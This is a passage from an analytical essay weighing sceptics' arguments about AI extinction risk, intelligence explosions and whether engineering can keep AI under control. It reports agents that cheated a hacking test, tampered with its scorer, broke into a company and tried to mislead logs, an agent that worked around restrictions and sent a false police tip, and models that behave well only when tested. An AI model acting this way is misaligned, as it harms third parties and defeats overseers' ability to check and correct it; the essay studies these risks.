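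The class of forecasts that sceptics like to cite includes those of people who warn about AI as well as people who sell it. In 2016 Hinton said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. Karpathy cites this forecast as very wrong, since there are more radiologists than ever. It is fair to discount Hinton's dates a little for this, along with those of anyone else who moves quickly from a test result to predicting that a profession will disappear.

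The history of self-driving forecasts is mainly useful for judging dates. Urmson's promise covered four and a half years. More than eleven years after he made it, nearly all teenagers still need a licence to drive, so the wait has been at least two and a half times as long as he hoped. Extending the time frame of Coxon's warning by the same factor would move its date from 2030 to about 2036 or later. That is a good reason to put much less weight on extinction by the end of this decade.

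The same correction has far less effect on an estimate that runs to 2100. If someone expects AI able to overpower humanity by 2035, nine years from now, multiplying the wait by two and a half moves the date to 2048 or 2049, and multiplying by four moves it to 2062. The wait would have to be more than eight times as long as forecast to push the date past 2100. The history of self-driving cars doesn't support a delay that long, because Waymo's cars arrived in San Francisco about ten years after Karpathy's perfect ride.

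Driverless cars arrived, though late, even though Uber, Lyft, Ford and General Motors all gave up, because one company had the money and patience to continue. An engineer who saw one of those four projects collapse has good evidence about how hard the problem was, but weaker evidence about whether another company would solve it. Someone who puts extinction by 2100 below 1% therefore needs a further reason, either that AI able to overpower people is much harder to build than a driverless car, or that people will control it once it exists.

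## Can AI improve itself without limit?

Unlike driverless cars, some AI systems already help build AI systems. If they came to do most of this work, progress might speed up so much that past delays would be a poor guide to the future. Several sceptical practitioners have therefore argued in detail that this process, called recursive self-improvement, will not lead to runaway progress.

### Good's argument

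The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the step Good left implicit, that the better machine designs a better one still, and so on.

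Good's definition almost directly implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but not that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each improvement might be smaller than the last, or take longer to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses economic models to show that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or a necessary input, such as computing power, runs short.

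### Chollet's premises

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI eventually, but he objected to the claim that one such system would then advance rapidly on its own. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

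Chollet began with the premise that no intelligence is fully general. He supported it with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method does better than random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence is always specialised, so that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human.

Yudkowsky replied that the average covers every conceivable world, almost all of which have no patterns to learn. If every possible sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, the next toss is still 50-50 after a thousand heads in a row. In our world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is probably rigged, and anyone who notices this will predict the next toss well. He concluded that the theorem sets no useful limit on AI, just as it did not stop people from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees.

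Chollet next argues that ability depends on a body, a culture and an environment. He points out that children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak properly, and he doubts that a human brain could run an octopus's body. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he adds that many people are probably as clever as Einstein but never meet the right problem at the right time. If the brain were the bottleneck, he argues, the cleverest people would have extraordinary power, and they don't.

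In reply to the argument about clever people, Yudkowsky argued that all human brains have nearly the same design, so people can learn little from the differences between them about what a different design could do. The limits of the cleverest chimpanzee, for example, don't show that humans can't reach the Moon. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, also responded in 2017. He partly sided with Chollet, agreeing that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people changed history.

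This premise is partly true. An AI system needs contact with the physical world to learn chemistry or plumbing, and that takes time. But the premise is weakest for AI research, the activity that matters for self-improvement, because that work happens almost entirely on computers. An agent that can read published research, write code and run experiments already has most of the environment a human AI researcher works in.

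Chollet also observed that no single person has ever designed a mind more intelligent than their own. He thought billions of people working over thousands of years might eventually manage it, but saw no reason to expect that one AI could. Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. In 2017 this DeepMind program learned Go by playing against itself, without any record of human games. Within three days it played far better than any person, although people had been accumulating knowledge of the game for centuries.

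Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own practice games and reliably measure whether it has improved. Some AI research is similar, such as making a program run faster, but some isn't, such as deciding which idea deserves a year of work. So although AlphaGo Zero disproves the general rule that one system can't surpass a civilisation's accumulated knowledge, it doesn't show that AI research is as easy to learn as Go.

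Barak found a better reply, which is that nobody needs a single genius. Simulating a population of merely average people would speed up discovery if there were more of them and they thought faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large such a population could be. OpenAI has enough computers to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day:

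10¹³ / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models. Even the low end, 2 million, is hundreds of times the number of researchers at the leading companies. So it is little comfort that no individual brain has designed a greater one.

The last premise is that science advances at a constant rate, however much effort goes into it. Chollet thought that physics had progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Barak disagreed, because science keeps producing better tools for doing science, such as computers, which physics made possible and physicists now use. Yudkowsky largely agreed with Chollet about recent decades, but blamed human bureaucracies for the steady pace and noted that the world economy has grown exponentially.

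Progress in physics has no agreed unit, so neither side can prove its description of it. A weaker version of Chollet's claim, that discoveries get harder to make over time, has good support. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required many more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. This is the best-supported premise, but Chollet's historical examples can't show whether the growing difficulty would slow progress by AI researchers. The number of human researchers in the US took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, while AI researchers could multiply much faster than ideas get harder to find.

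### The growth equation

The simplest model of the loop says that the rate at which ability *I* improves depends on how much ability there already is:

dI/dt = c · I^r

Here *c* sets the initial speed, and the exponent *r* sets how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If *r* is exactly 1, ability grows exponentially, like money at a fixed interest rate. Below 1, each gain helps less than proportionally and growth follows a power law, such as the square of the elapsed time when *r* is 0.5. Above 1, growth speeds up so much that the formula reaches infinity at a definite date:

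t = I₀^(1−r) / (c · (r − 1)), where I₀ is the starting ability

Every case in the table starts with an ability of 1 and *c* set to 1 per year, so they all begin at the same speed.

| Exponent *r* | 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 12 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 148 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite after 2 years |

Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord explains that a formula that gives an infinite value at some date must stop working before then, though it may describe growth well until it fails.

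A more practical weakness of the equation is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. A chess rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially if we measure the odds themselves. Most economists avoid this problem by measuring efficiency, meaning how little computation a system needs to do a given job. Ord objects that the resulting model describes a growing workforce rather than growing intelligence.

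### Evidence on the exponent

In the economists' version, *r* depends on two numbers. One of them, λ, measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress. The other, β, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, and the exponent works out as:

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore explosive if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 study of three areas of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes *r* 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, by which time AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

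The estimates are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of λ/β, which exceeds 1 whenever *r* does, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas. In two of those areas the 90% range extends below 1, and in one of the two it runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

The average for λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2^1.4, or 2.6. Economists usually assume less than a doubling, because researchers duplicate one another's work. A likely explanation, from Chan and colleagues, is that computing power grew at the same time as the research workforce, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, *r* would be 0.99, and the explosion would become ordinary exponential growth. Other errors bias the estimates downward, since most leave out improvements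 that developers make after pretraining.

Limited computing power could also hold the loop back, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu show that if extra researchers are a poor substitute for extra computers, AI labour alone cannot produce an explosion unless human researchers could already have produced one. Their data were inconclusive on how well one can replace the other. The answer depends partly on whether small experiments can predict what works in a very large model, which only the AI companies can measure.

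Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in AI ability must speed up research for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index. When efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, models gain roughly 6.5 points on the index. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that a given percentage of extra effort produces the same percentage of extra efficiency. Under that assumption, each point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents.

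By this estimate, the loop is real but too weak to accelerate without more computers or people. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and say that the 9% has been rising. The 15% threshold could also be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than efficiency, the return on that effort is lower than they assumed, and the threshold is higher.

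### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert bases his objection on the daily work of training models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI systems are becoming central to building AI. But he argues that the self-improvement loop has losses, and he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Some of the losses arise because agents are good at improving one number at a time, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at everything else. During his doctorate, many researchers hoped that AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, would transform the field, but it never changed his job.

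Adding agents causes other losses, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to direct them. A researcher gains a great deal from running three or four agents, but few people can think of useful tasks for 30 or 40 every day, let alone 300. Lambert also expects company politics to slow progress, because executives will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computers.

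The limit on what faster work can achieve has a simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share of work at human speed | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
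| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If a tenth of research work has to stay at human speed, research can never go more than ten times as fast. That rules out an explosion while the share stays at a tenth, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. The share may also shrink, which would raise the limit. Lambert's essay gives good reasons to expect delays, but it doesn't identify a part of the work that AI could never take over. Lambert also accepts that AI may soon be capable enough to substitute for most remote workers, so he is arguing only against a sudden takeoff.

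### Why Narayanan isn't losing sleep

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan said he took recursive self-improvement seriously but wasn't particularly worried about it. He finds the term too vague, because a company could announce either of two extremes as self-improvement. At one extreme, a model might propose thousands of small changes to its own design, and software would keep the ones that worked. He calls that a glorified version of AutoML. At the other, AI would replace the creativity of the world's hundreds of thousands of AI researchers.

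In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he also separates four achievements that people often treat as one: AI that builds its successor, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None of them implies any of the others. He expects self-improvement to produce large gains in speed and efficiency soon, because a computer can check those, but he doesn't expect it to produce creativity, which nobody knows how to test. He hypothesizes that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, sometimes overnight, and that today's models can't. He adds that some tasks, such as forecasting the exact weather a year ahead, have limits that no intelligence can pass.

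In Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI's ability to improve algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the broader skills the economy needs. They also describe growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until another part limits further progress. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, AI can make it at most twice as fast.

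But a narrow acceleration is less reassuring about catastrophe than about jobs, the main subject of Narayanan's talk. Cunningham and colleagues think it could plausibly cover AI research, much of mathematics, and coding in general, which includes hacking.

### Anthropic's internal figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, provides the most detailed evidence from inside a company. Favaro and Clark write that AI cannot yet design its own successor and may never do so, but that it could become able to sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

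| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Baseline in 2024 | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 |

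Favaro and Clark say the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude as without AI. If Narayanan is right about how small a part of a programmer's job coding is, even instant coding would add only about 50%. So either the staff greatly overestimated their gains or Claude had sped up much more than coding. Both are plausible, since METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, and Claude also runs experiments and diagnoses faults.

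The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison with people is more informative. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast.

The figures on next steps are the most relevant to research judgement, which Lambert and Narayanan expect to stay human for longest. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out badly, and asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Claude's score on these moments rose from 51% to 64% in only five months. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time, so Claude is still far from matching good human judgement.

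Claude did better when people supplied the goal. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. Lambert's theory predicts roughly this pattern.

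Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic too once Claude was writing most of the code, so the company now has Claude check every change before it is added. Automating steps like this can reduce the share of work done at human speed, which raises the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the overall speedup. Chan and colleagues cite later Anthropic figures, according to which AI completed 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. They also report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

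All of these numbers come from a company that sells the product they describe, and they measure activity inside the company more directly than progress in AI. They are good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but they can't show that *r* is above 1, because even if a company automated much of its research, each new idea could still be harder to find than the last.

### A loop with limits

Ord has a mathematical reason to doubt unlimited growth. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new system has to exist before it can help build the next one, and training a leading model can take three months or more. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year, so ability cannot become infinite by a given date, however large each improvement is.

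He thinks the most plausible course is that growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, settles into a much faster exponential once the research loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. It might level off because of physical limits on chips, a shortage of suitable training data or a dead end in the design of neural networks. So AI almost certainly can't improve itself without limit.

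A limit on self-improvement provides little protection, because nobody knows where it is. If each round of improvement took three months and doubled a system's ability, growth would be exponential with no explosion, but ability would still rise 16-fold in a year. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky compares this to a supernova, which is destructive even though its heat is finite.

A weak loop could also matter a great deal. Suppose AI triples the speed of research for five years and then progress stops. By the end of 2031, AI would be about as capable as it would otherwise have become in 2041, and the engineers responsible for controlling it would have had five years to learn how instead of fifteen.

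## Can ordinary engineering keep advanced AI under control?

How much those lost years would matter depends on how hard AI is to control. LeCun and Ng expect engineers to learn to control AI the way they learned to make aircraft safe, by building systems, finding faults and fixing them. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did things on other people's computers that the companies had not intended, so we can now compare this expectation with some real failures.

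### LeCun's objectives and guardrails

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* has a long explanation by LeCun, from March 2024, of how he thinks people will keep control. He granted that language models "are not controllable". Developers can make a dangerous answer rarer but cannot rule it out. LeCun wants to replace these models with a system that predicts the results of many possible plans, scores them and carries out the best one:

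chosen plan = the plan *a* with the lowest T(a) + G₁(a) + G₂(a) + …

T(a) measures how badly a plan does the task. Each G is a guardrail, a penalty for one kind of bad result. LeCun's examples are one guardrail that makes the system obey people and another that stops it from obeying when that would hurt someone else.

Checking a plan before acting on it is an advantage, but guardrails will sometimes miss harmful plans. Suppose one correctly penalises 99.9% of them. It will almost certainly stop a weak planner that considers a single harmful plan. A strong planner that considers a million of them will find about 1,000 that the guardrail misses, and it will choose one of these if that plan does the task better than every safe plan. The same guardrail therefore protects people less as the planner improves.

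LeCun does not claim he can prove such a system safe. He expects guardrails to fail sometimes and developers to correct them, and he called it "ridiculous" to think that getting one slightly wrong would kill everyone. He argues that early mistakes would be small because the first such systems would be about as intelligent as a cat. Many groups would build them, and the well-behaved ones could police any that went rogue. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 conversation with Ng, he said that if a small trial shows that a product does real harm, its maker should stop deploying it and correct the fault.

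Nobody has built the system LeCun describes. While he was still at Meta, he told a World Economic Forum panel that existing AI was "not very controllable" and that he expected a new kind within three to five years. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are safe by design, "not by fine-tuning", the method developers use to make language models safer. Yet in Seoul in October 2026 he cited fine-tuning as a reason not to worry about language models. If his earlier view was right, his optimism about control applies to a future replacement and not to the agents companies are running now.

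### Belrose and Pope on adjusting a network

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a case that covers today's models and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. Steven Byrnes, who replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), is much more pessimistic.

Belrose and Pope start from the access that developers have to a neural network. Developers can read every parameter, and training adjusts each one directly, whereas a parent can only reward or punish a child from outside and guess at the effect. Belrose and Pope therefore call a network a white box, though they don't mean that anyone understands the parameters. Developers also choose everything the network receives during training, and they can repeat a situation thousands of times with small variations. In her reply to critics, Belrose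 added that developers can cut a model's reasoning short, force it to explain itself in human language, or restore an earlier version.

Belrose and Pope conclude that an AI could hardly keep a secret plan to kill people, because training would dismantle the parts of the network that held the plan and use them to improve performance instead. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a forum post, disputes this, arguing that training rewards only what a model does during training. A capable model that wanted something other than what it was being trained to do, and understood that it was in training, would still do its tasks well to get through training. Its skills would then improve without its aim changing.

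Sam Marks, commenting below Byrnes's post, accepted that developers have these advantages over parents and teachers, but described a less dramatic failure. Suppose human raters press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer makes them happy. If the two always occur together in training, nobody can tell whether the model has learned to make people happy or to get the button pressed. The difference appears only when the model finds a way to get the button pressed without making people happy.

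Belrose and Pope finally argue that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, so the process can continue indefinitely. This requires very reliable handovers, because failures compound. Even if each handover has a 99% chance of success, 20 in a row have only an 82% chance. In a comment on the post, Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted the argument for systems that really share people's goals, but not for systems that are safe only because of the safeguards around them. A system of the second kind might sabotage the work that people find hardest to check, such as the design of its successor.

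### What happened in July and October 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood work on its premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt, summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, which grew out of an unauthorised message board where agents had been helping one another cheat on a hacking test. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computing resources that the group could share.

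None of these motives is a wish to harm people or rule them. That fits LeCun's claim that a desire to dominate evolved in social species like baboons and chimpanzees and won't appear in AI unless somebody builds it in. But the agents attacked a company without such a desire. Their behaviour is much closer to Marks's example of the thumbs-up button, because they pursued the score instead of the skill it was supposed to measure.

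The investigation also supports Belrose and Pope on one point, that AIs can be inspected in ways people cannot. The researchers could study about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Agents had tried to make the records of their work misleading, but the researchers did not see them succeed in altering the original log, and found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. However, inspection prevents harm only if someone does it in time and acts on it. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack.

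In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip ended up as spam, but that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

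These failures did far less damage than the break-in, but they happened at a second company, so carelessness specific to OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

### Bad engineering or bad goals?

LeCun blames the leaky sandboxes, and told Forlini that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Jordan told Cerf that the main cause was "bad engineering practices", and accused OpenAI of running rather stupid experiments in which it let agents do whatever they wanted. Marcus points out in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that for the test OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its actual product would have and that might have prevented the attack. He therefore treats the episode as roughly the worst that could happen, though he still finds it disconcerting.

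LeCun's remark supports alignment researchers more than he seems to intend. OpenAI had asked the agents to do well on a test. If breaking into another company counts as doing exactly that, then the researchers are right to warn that an instruction is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The system LeCun wants to build would have the same problem, since it too would pursue whatever objective its developers managed to write down.

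Alignment researchers mostly think the problem lies in the agents' goals and will grow as agents become more capable. A more capable agent will find more ways to raise its score and hide them better. Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Cotra, another of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The same fear that models will learn to game their grading led Paul Christiano to warn in November of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia.

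Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with security specialists that OpenAI took too few precautions and that known methods would have stopped the attack. But they argue that companies need more than 30-year-old security practice, because controlling agents, in the sense of limiting what they can do whatever their goals are, is an unsolved problem that will get harder as agents improve. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies and governments invest enough in it.

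| Who | What went wrong in July | What would prevent a repeat | Outlook for stronger agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | OpenAI built leaky test environments | Competent design | Good, with a new kind of AI |
| Jordan | OpenAI ran reckless experiments | Normal engineering discipline | Dismisses superintelligence as science fiction |
| Many alignment researchers | The agents had learned to chase scores | Better goals as well as better security | Worse, because agents will hide more |
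| Kapoor and Narayanan | OpenAI did not use known controls | Using them, and inventing better ones | Cautiously good, if investment keeps up |

The explanations are compatible, because a break-in happens only if an agent tries and the barrier fails. Suppose a barrier stops 99% of independent attempts. If seven agents each try once, the chance that at least one gets through is about 7%. With 700 agents, it is about 99.9%. Giving agents better goals would reduce the number of attempts, and better security would reduce the share that succeed, so each makes the other more valuable.

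Kapoor and Narayanan prefer control because they think extra money will do more good there than in alignment. The July attack supports their view for current agents, since OpenAI had not used known controls that were available. Outside controls work best in layers, such as isolation, narrow permissions and monitoring. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. But if 5% of attempts exploit a weakness that all three layers share, about 5% get through, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help. A more capable agent is more likely to find such a weakness, which is one reason control could become harder even for a company that takes it seriously.

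Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, draw a more sceptical conclusion from the same events. Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra is a student at Oxford. They think that a fully general intelligence would have stepped back and asked whether its instructions still made sense, and that the agents didn't because their intelligence isn't fully general. This may be right, but it isn't very reassuring, because an agent that cannot question a bad plan may still be very good at carrying it out.

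### How far the jet engine comparison goes

LeCun's favourite comparison is with the turbojet. An airliner with two engines can safely fly halfway around the world, and he says this is because engineers spent decades refining the design, not because anyone discovered a general principle of safety. He says manufacturers have no separate group for turbojet safety, because a better engine is also a safer one.

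The comparison is good evidence that engineers can make a complicated and dangerous machine extremely reliable without a complete theory, but they learned a great deal from accidents. In 1954 two Comet airliners, among the first passenger jets, broke up in the air and killed everyone on board. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and repeatedly pressurised a whole fuselage in a water tank until it cracked, which showed that metal fatigue was to blame. The industry was able to learn from these crashes, and all the AI incidents of 2026 were recoverable in the same sense. An irreversible loss of control would not be, so LeCun's argument depends on developers learning enough from recoverable failures before they face an irreversible one.

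In his 2023 conversation with LeCun, Ng supported strict containment for research on dangerous viruses, because no government can recall a virus once it is out, but he saw no realistic risk of AI escaping. He thought an escape would require general AI that could outsmart billions of people, and that such AI was decades or centuries away. In July 2026, agents far weaker than that got out of a test environment. Ng also argued that governments can order companies to shut down their servers. This argument has held up better, though it depends on people knowing which servers to shut down.

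Unlike an engine, an AI model may also adapt its behaviour to inspection. Suppose 10% of new designs have a serious hidden fault and a test catches 90% of the faulty ones. A design that passes then has only a 1.1% chance of being faulty. Now suppose that faulty AI models often recognise a test and behave well during it, so that the test catches only 10% of them. A model that passes still has a 9.1% chance of being faulty, barely lower than the 10% chance before testing. The July agents did try to mislead, though their attempts were crude and mainly targeted an automatic scorer.

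LeCun's account leaves out aviation's accident investigators, who are independent of the manufacturers. The METR and Redwood team could study only what OpenAI had agreed to, which excluded how well its safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would be effective. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation might take weeks or months, and would examine whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. Without knowing this, a developer could easily block one route out of a test and leave the agents just as inclined to look for another.

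The best reply on LeCun's behalf is that people can learn the same lessons from small early failures as from large ones. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the "rogue" behaviour became public while the agents were still far from being able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. This is evidence for the optimists, because some pessimistic scenarios involve an AI that behaves perfectly until it is strong enough to win, and the July agents did not behave that way.

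However, small failures help only if somebody notices them and acts on them. OpenAI's agents had already attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, before they broke into Hugging Face, but the details came out only in September. According to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, the Financial Times reported that earlier tests had shown OpenAI's models could escape their environments and attempt real damage, and that the company had been warned its training approach could lead to such a hack. Small failures had come first, as the optimists expected, but OpenAI did not prevent the larger one.

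### Does "preventable" justify a low estimate?

Jordan contrasts OpenAI with chemical engineering, where he says nobody would have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. But chemical engineering has had accidents that people knew how to prevent. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people while several of the plant's safety systems were switched off or out of order. An estimate of extinction risk therefore depends on whether people will take the steps that could prevent a disaster, as well as on whether such steps exist.

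Take two figures from practitioner B, the hypothetical engineer who trusts control: an 80% chance of AI able to overpower humanity, and a 50% chance that losing control of it would be fatal to everyone. Suppose also that good engineering leaves a 1% chance of losing control of such AI, and that without it the chance is 50%. The extinction estimate then depends on how likely developers are to use good engineering:

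| Chance that good engineering is in use | Chance of losing control | Extinction estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 10.2% |

The inputs are illustrative, but they show why confidence in the engineering isn't enough. The engineering works 99% of the time in every row, yet the estimate ranges from 0.4% to 10%. It also isn't enough for most companies to be careful. If ten developers each have an independent 99% chance of using good engineering, the chance that all ten do is about 90%, and if a single failure is enough, the estimate is about 2.3%.

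LeCun and Jordan could answer that incidents like July's will make companies more careful, as crashes did with airlines. This is plausible, and Anthropic's suspension of live internet access is a small example. But competition discourages caution, because safeguards take time and money. Byrnes argues that even if controlling AI turned out to be technically easy, competition and poor coordination would still make a takeover a serious danger. A developer that skips a precaution may reach the market first and have no accident for years, so it may not lose customers the way a manufacturer does when its engines explode.

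Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how the companies organise themselves, so that engineers use the safeguards that exist. Both measures would raise the values in the first column of the table. LeCun accepted in 2023 that governments should regulate AI products as they regulate drugs and aircraft, but he saw no point in regulating research and development. His rule that companies should stop deploying a harmful product wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, because the agents were still in a test.

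## How did the sceptics revise their views after reasoning models?

Many of the sceptics expected AI to stay weak, which would make controlling it a less urgent problem. One of them, Chollet, had to reconsider on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, had solved most of a set of puzzles he had designed to expose what language models could not do.

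### Chollet's puzzles

Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as "fill each enclosed shape with yellow". The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions helps little. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

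o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit on computing costs for the public leaderboard, and a version that used 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. Willison (2024) reproduced Chollet's verdict, which was that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way no GPT model ever had and that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

The result had limits because OpenAI had trained o3 on the puzzles published for that purpose, which made the format familiar even though the test puzzles were not. Chollet also thinks people misread what solving the test shows. In a later post that Willison collected, he described it as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In his view, passing it proves only that a system has some of this ability, while a system that fails can hardly adapt at all.

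o3 did not contradict his theory. He had long distinguished practised skill from intelligence, and he thought bigger models were mostly acquiring more skill. o3's gain came from working through each puzzle at length, so he could still write, in the abstract of *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". He changed his date instead. In 2025 he cut the time he expected general AI to take from about ten years to about five. In 2026 he spoke of the early 2030s, which is close to what "five years" had meant the year before.

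### A test that lasted six months

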